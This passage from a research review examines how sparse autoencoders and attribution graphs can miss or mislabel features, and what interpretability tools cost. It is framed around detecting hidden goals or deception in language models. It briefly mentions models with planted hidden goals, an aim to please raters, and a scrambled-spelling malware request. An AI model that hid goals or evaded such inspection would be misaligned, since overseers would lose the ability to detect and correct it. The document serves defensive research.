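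SAEs did learn these latents, so they are only indirect evidence about what SAEs miss. Some dense latents in the middle layers were harder to dismiss because they seemed to track the current topic, whatever it was. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these latents' directions and asked a language model to judge which topic the resulting text favoured. For the latents that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same passage, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. If a model tracked its current aim in this way, an investigator looking for a latent with one fixed meaning could easily miss that aim.

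Very small components of an activation may also have little effect on a model's output, but the experiment in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) is better evidence that random noise has little effect than that faint features do. Random changes to a real activation hardly affected GPT-2 small's output until they became fairly large. In one example, the output barely moved until the activation had turned by 40 degrees, while a component with 0.5% of the squared length would turn it by only about 4. Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation is that a random change spreads over many features and leaves each too weak to matter. A goal with its own direction would be concentrated in one feature. They also reported that changes towards other real activations took effect sooner than random changes, but a later note on the post says the comparison may have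 been flawed.

### Information that ends up in the errors

Some recent work has found useful information in SAE errors, the part of the activations that SAEs leave out. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether a model's activations reveal that developers used a particular document to fine-tune it. The researchers trained some detectors on SAE copies and others on the errors. In Pythia, a family of open models, the copies made detection harder, but detectors trained on the errors recovered much of the lost signal. The errors were more informative than the copies in all ten combinations of model and SAE, and neither document length nor word choice explained the difference. Which documents a model was trained on could matter for safety, though this is not a goal, and the SAEs partly lost that information. But the detectors needed labelled examples,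 and someone with labels could skip the SAE and train a probe on the original activations. Google DeepMind has found that probes lose accuracy when they get SAE copies instead.

The way researchers train a dictionary affects what it loses. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. They used a crosscoder, an SAE with one shared dictionary for two models, which is a natural way to look for a goal that later training has added. But with the usual sparsity penalty, the crosscoder sometimes left a concept out of its reconstruction of the earlier model's activations, even though the concept was present in them. The concept ended up in the error and looked as if chat training had introduced it. A rule similar to TopK almost eliminated this problem. The improved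 crosscoder also found latents specific to the chat model for detecting false information and for several kinds of refusal.

A goal hidden in the SAE's reconstruction errors should still be detectable by intervention. If the goal affects the model's behaviour, later layers must be using it, so removing it should change that behaviour. An investigator with a suspicious transcript could replace the model's activations with their SAE reconstructions and check whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears, adding back the linear and nonlinear errors separately might show where the cause was. However, removing the errors also damages the model in general, so the behaviour could disappear for that reason alone.

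The online post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines a grammar task in Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a plural verb such as "go". The post identifies a set of latents and error terms that handled the task. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations made performance collapse, but then restoring a small group of latents from the middle and later layers brought it back completely. One explanation the post suggests is that errors in earlier layers contain unfinished versions of features that SAEs in later layers can represent. The work is preliminary and did not test this idea directly. If the idea is correct, an investigator could find some of what one SAE misses by checking other layers, but would need an SAE for each.

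## Latents that miss their own concept, and the lack of ground truth

An SAE can also mislead an investigator in the part of an activation that it does reconstruct. Finding no active "deception" latent in a transcript is reassuring only if such latents activate whenever the model represents deception. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of assumption on a much simpler concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word.

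### A latent for S that misses "short"

The team gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activations at the word in question. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then found the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE that best matched the probe's direction. No SAE's letter latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few latents active per token, the letter latents were seldom active on words starting with other letters, but they missed many words starting with their own. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer words but had more false alarms.

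One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", although Gemma could spell the word and the S probe classified it correctly. A latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar forms was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity to the S probe, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the S direction as the main latent would have.

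Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced Gemma's preference for the letter S over other letters. After the researchers removed the S component from that latent's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore contained the information that "short" starts with S, and Gemma was using it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty explains why it happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation for "snake" is s. The activation for "short" is s + t, because the word always starts with S. Two dictionaries can copy both activations perfectly:

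| | Separate concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | s | s |
| Direction of latent 2 | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Activity of latents 1 and 2 on "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activity of latents 1 and 2 on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has a lower loss, so training favours it. Its encoder can keep latent 1 inactive on "short" by scoring it with the direction s − t, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". A TopK SAE has no penalty term, but its training similarly favours using one latent in place of two, because that leaves room for another.

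Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents and in those with larger dictionaries, so enlarging the dictionary, the obvious remedy for missing concepts, makes this problem worse. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect.

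The same could happen with deception. Suppose a model has a general concept of deceiving the user and a narrower one of deceiving the user about test results. The narrower concept always involves the general one, so an SAE with a latent for each could reduce its sparsity penalty by keeping the general latent inactive whenever the deception is about test results. The active latent's label might mention only test results. Nobody knows how often this happens, since Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters. They suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions could serve as a warning. In the example above, latent 1 has encoder direction s − t and decoder direction s, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. But a mismatch can have other causes.

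### Dictionaries of different sizes

Feature splitting, a related effect in which several latents divide one concept between them, is less of a problem. In one Gemma Scope SAE, two latents shared the concept "starts with L", one for capitals and one for lower case. Anthropic's San Francisco latents split similarly as its dictionaries grew. An investigator who finds all the latents for a concept can combine them, and may even prefer the finer division.

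If splitting only divided broad concepts into narrower ones, larger dictionaries might eventually reach a final set of units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a set in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

One way to compare SAEs of different sizes is to move latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it gets worse, the latent has duplicated information already there. One experiment did this with SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and with two for Gemma 2 2B. Between the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the other, including a latent for the phrase "make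 sure".

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine latents add no information, but they reduce the sparsity penalty because fewer are active at a time.

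The researchers then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may be partly a combination of other concepts and partly a unit of its own.

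These results make it harder to interpret estimates of how many features remain undiscovered. Amodei's guess of a billion concepts and Olah's estimate of missing coffee shops both assume a definite number of things to count. If six latents can replace nine, the total depends partly on the dictionary. A large dictionary might represent hiding abilities from evaluators with one latent, while a smaller one uses separate latents for concealment, abilities and tests.

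Leask and colleagues think that SAEs can be useful even if their units aren't canonical, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and includes no dictionary as large as Anthropic's. Their advice seems right for an investigator who has found a latent that exposes a goal, since the discovery is still valuable even if another SAE would have divided the concept differently. But an investigator who has found nothing has searched only one of many possible dictionaries, and a hidden goal might have been easier to recognise in another.

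### How often a latent responds to similar text

Absorption is one reason a latent may be inactive on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses whatever their cause. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent. They didn't give the model a label, because a vague label could have caused the failures.

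Most latents had high sensitivity. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94, meaning that latents were active on an average of 92 to 94% of the new passages. In those with about a million latents, it was between 0.85 and 0.87. Sensitivity also fell as the number of latents grew in all seven SAE designs in a second collection, which covered Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

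A convincing label did not guarantee high sensitivity. In one of the million-latent dictionaries, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic test. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new passages do not seem to explain this. Human judges looked at 62 passages that had failed to activate the latent and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

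Misses of this kind can be systematic. If one latent always absorbs another on a certain phrase, checking a hundred transcripts that contain the phrase will produce a hundred misses. The averages also leave out many of the latents most relevant to rare goals. To be included, a latent had to be active in at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, or about once in 133,000 tokens. It also had to stay active when the researchers shortened its passages. Together these rules excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries.

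### Mixed meanings that remain

False alarms are the opposite problem, and some come from latents that still have several unrelated meanings. Labels usually come from a latent's strongest activations, so its weaker activations can easily mean something else. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Pythia-6.9B. One latent's label covers both the word "security" and the fragment "oz", which a language model guessed was short for ounces. The three passages that activate the latent most strongly all contain "Security", so the "oz" passages presumably activated it more weakly.

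Strong activations don't always have a single clear meaning either. Another latent from the same model was most active on an unreadable symbol, part of a file path, and the tokens "in JDK". Its label, which describes punctuation and grammatical elements that separate words, hardly fits any of them.

This makes it difficult to choose a threshold. An investigator who ignores weak activations will miss a faintly represented goal, but one who counts them will also find passages where the latent is active for reasons unrelated to its label. Tian and colleagues did not examine how strongly latents were active, so their sensitivity scores do not help with this choice.

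### How researchers score labels

Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label, so language models usually write the explanations. To score an explanation, researchers give it to a model, sometimes the one that wrote it, which tries to predict when the latent is active. There are three common versions of the test:

- In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is on each token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values. This is expensive.
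- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens.
- In fuzzing, the researchers mark certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activated the latent.

For detection and fuzzing, researchers often report the probability that the model ranks a correct case above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

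A latent's label can score well even if it describes something that tends to accompany the cause of the latent's activity, rather than the cause itself. Suppose a latent tracks whether an answer will please the person rating it, and pleasing answers are usually polite. The label "polite answers" would then predict the latent's activity fairly well. An investigator looking for a hidden aim to please raters would see a harmless label with a good score.

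Labels that are far too broad can also score well, as in Gao and colleagues' example of "the word stop". Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 10,000, and its label fits those passages and nine times as many others. If a detection test uses 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, fewer than one test in 20 will include a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent. The label will nearly always get an almost perfect score, even though the latent is inactive in 90% of the passages that the label fits.

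### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether high scores require a trained model. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, which give each token its starting activation, and in another they randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training. They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels.

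In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work at Anthropic found that label scores did separate the two in a one-layer network. The test is therefore least informative for the larger models, which matter more for safety.

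A random network has not learned any concepts, but it still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. In one untrained network, a latent was active on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. In a randomised network, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The Llama model generated the explanation that this second latent represents nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

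Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. The trained models' latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the random models' latents did not. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. But the average label score doesn't reflect this difference, so a developer who reported that a dictionary's labels scored 0.9 would have given little evidence that the dictionary contained concepts as abstract as a goal.

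### Tests with known answers

A better test would compare latents with ground truth, which ordinary language models lack, apart from any goals that researchers have planted in them. Board games provide some ground truth, because anyone can work out the position from the moves. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from chess models with trained weights than from ones with random weights. This result is more favorable to SAEs than the Pythia results, but the contrast may be due to a difference between text and chess. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so an SAE can seem to have found the concept when it has found only the word. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare or tied to a single token.

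Researchers know every feature in synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct number to keep active. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

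The team then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, roughly what Gao and colleagues' formula gives for a GPT-4 dictionary of 16.8 million latents. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without finding most of the features, even when every feature is a single direction.

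SAEs may do better on real models than these percentages suggest. The invented activations had one active feature for every five dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, which suggests less crowding, although nobody knows the true number of active features. TopK's near-perfect result in the simpler case shows that the failure also depends on the SAE's design.

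In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the invented data more realistic. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models are also smaller than the number of features. They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails when all features are directions is unlikely to work on a real model, where some features may not be directions. None of the designs they tested got a perfect score.

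The matching pursuit design chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the data not yet reconstructed. It reconstructed the data better than the other designs, but only by exploiting the overlap between features, and it did not learn the true features. This is a reason for caution about the similar, slower search that Engels and colleagues tried, because a small drop in error doesn't show that the search chose the right latents. Methods that explain activations in English have the same problem, since an explanation can allow a good reconstruction and still be false.

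### Matryoshka SAEs

Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE uses nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the whole dictionary, and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The training loss adds up the errors of all the groups, so general concepts tend to end up in the early latents.

The earlier example with "short" shows why this should help. Suppose the first group contains only latent 1 and the second contains both latents. If latent 1 is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If latent 1 is active, only t is missing and the squared error is 1. The second group has zero error in either case. Absorption now raises the total reconstruction error from 1 to 2, which outweighs the saving from having one fewer active latent when the sparsity penalty is small.

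In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best and were the most accurate at detecting when those features were active. But they explained less variance than other designs, so a developer who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction score would have rejected the one with the best latents.

Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, where no feature depended on another. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka latents fell as dictionaries grew, as it did for other designs. The nested groups seem to help with general and specific concepts but don't solve the problem of rare features.

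### Checks without an answer key

Korznikov and colleagues also worked with real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with one version whose decoder directions were frozen at random values and another whose encoder directions were. In a third version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

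| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding chosen concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing chosen facts by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 that it learned in training. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 can carry a lot of information. Good scores for this version are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than good scores for the fully fixed versions would be. Even so, the tests barely distinguish dictionaries that were free to learn their directions from those that weren't. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) proposes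 to check three such tests on SynthSAEBench data by measuring whether SAEs that score well also match the true features.

The last row of the table matters for the argument that interventions can replace ground truth. The partly random SAEs scored just as well on editing, so a good average score does not show that a dictionary's latents match the features a model uses. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" latent and Gemma's preference for S fell, they still had good evidence that something in that latent's direction affected the answer. That evidence does not require knowing the model's true features, and it would hold even if the direction were partly random.

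Interventions can also give false reassurance. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by then the model had copied the first letter to a later token. Deleting a latent at the original word then had little effect, even though the model still used the information. An investigator who deleted a latent for a hidden goal too late in the network, or at the wrong token, could wrongly conclude that the goal had no influence.

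## The cost of explaining Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Gemma models

Sceptics often say that interpretability costs too much for developers to use on the models they release, in which case even a tool with accurate latents would be little help. Developers have to pay for training the tools, storing the activations they learn from, naming the latents, and the hours people spend turning latents into a finding. A large company can afford the computing and storage, at least for incomplete tools on fairly small models, but human time is much harder to buy.

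### Training and storage

Google DeepMind has published figures for two large collections of tools. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The team trained SAEs at three places in each layer of the two smaller models: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately; and the main stream of activations that both feed into. The main release has over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many latents are active.

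The work used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI spent on training GPT-3, its 2020 language model. If GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, 20% of that is roughly 35,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its maximum speed. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $105,000, not counting salaries. A single SAE takes far less compute. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion activations would take about a day.

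Storage was a bigger engineering problem. An activation in the 9-billion-parameter model is a list of 3,584 numbers, each four bytes long. Eight billion activations from one place in one of the model's 42 layers therefore fill about 100 tebibytes. In total, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again once.

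The second collection covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the earlier figure, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Each layer has 12 SAEs, one for each combination of the same three places, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so the base and chat versions together have about 4,500 SAEs, not counting extra ones for four layers of each model. As far as Google DeepMind knew, no AI lab had openly released a larger set of interpretability tools. The largest open models are still many times bigger than 27 billion parameters.

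### Naming the latents

The price of naming latents by machine is easy to estimate for Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of 262,144 latents. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- To write a label, a language model reads 4,000 tokens of passages and instructions and writes 100.
- To test the label, it reads another 6,000 tokens and writes 100.
- The model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.
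- The developer labels every latent once, including dead ones.

A label then costs 0.45 cents, and testing it costs another 0.65 cents.

| What the developer labels | Latents | Labels only | Labels and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place in one layer | 262,144 | $1,200 | $2,900 |
| One place in all 62 layers | 16.3 million | $73,000 | $180,000 |
| All three places in all 62 layers | 48.8 million | $220,000 | $540,000 |

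A labelling model that cost ten times as much would multiply every figure by ten. People would be far slower. At five minutes per latent, one person would need almost 22,000 hours, or about 12 years of work, to label a single dictionary.

Explaining a model becomes prohibitively expensive only if the aim is a complete list of its features. OpenAI guessed that a frontier model would have billions or trillions of them. At the same rate, labelling and testing a billion latents would cost $11 million, and a trillion would cost $11 billion.

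Labels that cost little can still be poor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage of work with SAEs and the stage where that work becomes less reliable. The paper critiques a newer method that generates descriptions of activations directly. This method removes the labelling stage but requires developers to train two adapted copies of the model.

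### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Labels describe latents one at a time. To show that a goal drives an answer, an investigator also has to know how latents combine to produce that answer. Anthropic published two papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for studying these combinations, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

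The method relies on a transcoder. An SAE copies an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what goes into it. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each latent reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output there and at every later layer. With aᵢ as the list of latent activities at layer i, the prediction for layer 3 is:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here D₁₃ holds the directions that latents in layer 1 add to layer 3, and so on. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its error was about 22%, and like the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, it was incomplete.

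Ameisen and colleagues estimate that such a transcoder would take about 210 H100 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 2 million latents, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion model, with 5 million latents. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $600 and $11,500. The estimated compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents, training tokens and layers, and to the length of the activations. Anthropic trained Haiku's transcoder on about 16 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion in the larger Gemma estimate. If Haiku had the same number of layers and activation length as Gemma 2 9B, its transcoder would have cost 32 times as much, or about $370,000. Haiku's real dimensions aren't public, so this figure is rough.

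McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2* that, with simple methods, doubling the number of layers a tool spans quadruples the compute it needs. They avoided most of this increase by calculating only with active latents, but the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that people tracing computations in the larger models may want smaller dictionaries, because the compute required can grow very large.

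A replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but substitutes the transcoder's predictions for its MLP outputs. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. Small errors at each layer build up, so a replacement like this is a poor guide to any single answer.

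The researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed, then add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output. The local version's output always matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

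The corrections appear in Anthropic's diagrams as error nodes. They influence later latents, but the diagrams don't show what produces them. In one test, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The prompt was very unlike ordinary text, which probably made the transcoder's predictions worse. A hidden goal with a strange trigger could be hard to trace for the same reason.

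### Pruning and testing the graph

The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, covers one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. A connection's weight is the earlier node's activity multiplied by a strength that is fixed for that prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the weights of a latent's incoming connections add up to its score before the activation threshold. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections.

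Researchers prune the graph to make it readable. To measure each node's influence on the output, they ignore the signs of the weights and scale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1. They then multiply the connections along each path from the node to the output and add up the results for all paths. If A is the matrix of scaled connections, the influences are A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

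Suppose an output gets 70% of its input from one latent and 30% from an error node, and the latent gets 60% of its input from a word in the prompt and 40% from another error node. The word's influence on the output is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the two error nodes account for the other 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph explains by adding up the influence of all the words in the prompt. This total was 0.61 in one of their example graphs, which used a transcoder with 10 million latents.

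By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 connections. The method is better suited to finding the main cause of a token than to finding hidden goals, because a goal that slightly influenced every token could fall below the cutoff each time and still change a long answer a great deal.

People then label the remaining latents and group related ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could handle the range of cases. They sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

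The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by intervention. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows "Texas" latents active between the question and the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those latents and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld, who are otherwise critical of the field, treat this kind of test as the best available standard of evidence, because the answer comes from the real model and could have contradicted the explanation.

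Other tests gave more mixed results. The influence of one latent on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. The researchers usually changed several latents at once and picked the layer where the change had the largest effect, so their successful interventions confirm only the broad outline of a graph.

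### Human time per finding

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Graphs take considerable time to understand. If a researcher spent three hours on each prompt, successful or not, each satisfying explanation would take 12 hours on average. Studying 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of work for one person, and produce about 250 explanations, most of them for a single token. The three hours are an assumption, but even at half that, checking a model's ordinary use would take far too much work.

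Many of the failures aren't due to a lack of time. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting latents and adding this information to the graphs. That should let people explain more prompts, but it also gives them more to read.

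Other groups can now avoid much of the set-up work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Whether cost is decisive

For many safety questions, developers don't need any of these tools. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and an offset, while an SAE with 131,072 latents on the same activations has about 940 million parameters. Training the probe mainly requires labelled examples. A developer can train one SAE for one layer in about a day. Ameisen and colleagues say that simpler transcoders, or even a model's own neurons, can produce useful graphs.

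The sceptics' strongest argument is that the work has to be repeated, because a dictionary for one model doesn't fit the next and companies keep releasing models. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been trained to have a hidden goal, they trained another transcoder for it, with 10 million latents. But researchers don't always have to start again for a new version of an old model. McDougall and colleagues made their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base model's SAEs further on conversations. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind which found that this usually requires replacing few latents. This saves the most work when models differ only in their later training, which is also the stage at which a developer might accidentally introduce a hidden goal.

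Even if a company had to spend several hundred thousand dollars on tools for each major model, that would be little compared with the cost of developing the model. Cost therefore seems a weak objection to building partial tools, though a strong one to building a complete inventory. Spending more also wouldn't fix the tools' failure to detect some of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant chance that their method misses the computation that matters for safety.

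### AI labour and its errors

AI could relieve the shortage of human time. Some researchers are trying to automate the reading of graphs as well as the labelling of latents. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an online forum post, reports results for Gemma 2 2B on short factual prompts. It does not claim that the method would work unchanged on larger models, long chains of reasoning or adversarial prompts, and some of its planned causal tests had not yet been run.

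Reading raw latents is the more pressing problem for investigators at Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant latents but still found it unwieldy to study transcripts this way. A 500-token answer with 100 active latents per token produces 50,000 activations. If each label is 20 tokens long, an AI reader at the price assumed above could read the labels for all of them for about a dollar.

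If the AI model that reads the activations wrongly flags one in 10,000 as suspicious, it will raise five false alarms per answer, or 5,000 in a thousand answers. At half an hour each, people would need 2,500 hours to dismiss them. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce the number of alarms but miss more real problems. Developers would also have to trust the model doing the reading, which might be closely related to the model under investigation.

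People make labelling mistakes as well. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the error because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see which ones activated the latent. Nobody can list every situation that counts as deceiving an evaluator, so a similar mistake about a latent for deception would be much harder to catch.

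## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests

Nobody can check an SAE's latents against a language model's true features, so researchers at Google DeepMind judged SAEs by whether they helped with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results online in March 2025. Their team, which had built Gemma Scope, reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible, or at least come close to the best existing method. They wanted a task that had a measurable score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might favor SAEs.

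The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts, meaning that the user is asking the model for help in doing harm. A prompt counts as harmful even if its wording tricks the model into complying. The team knew which prompts were harmful, so it could check the results.

### Three kinds of probe

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 prompts of kinds the probes had not been trained on.

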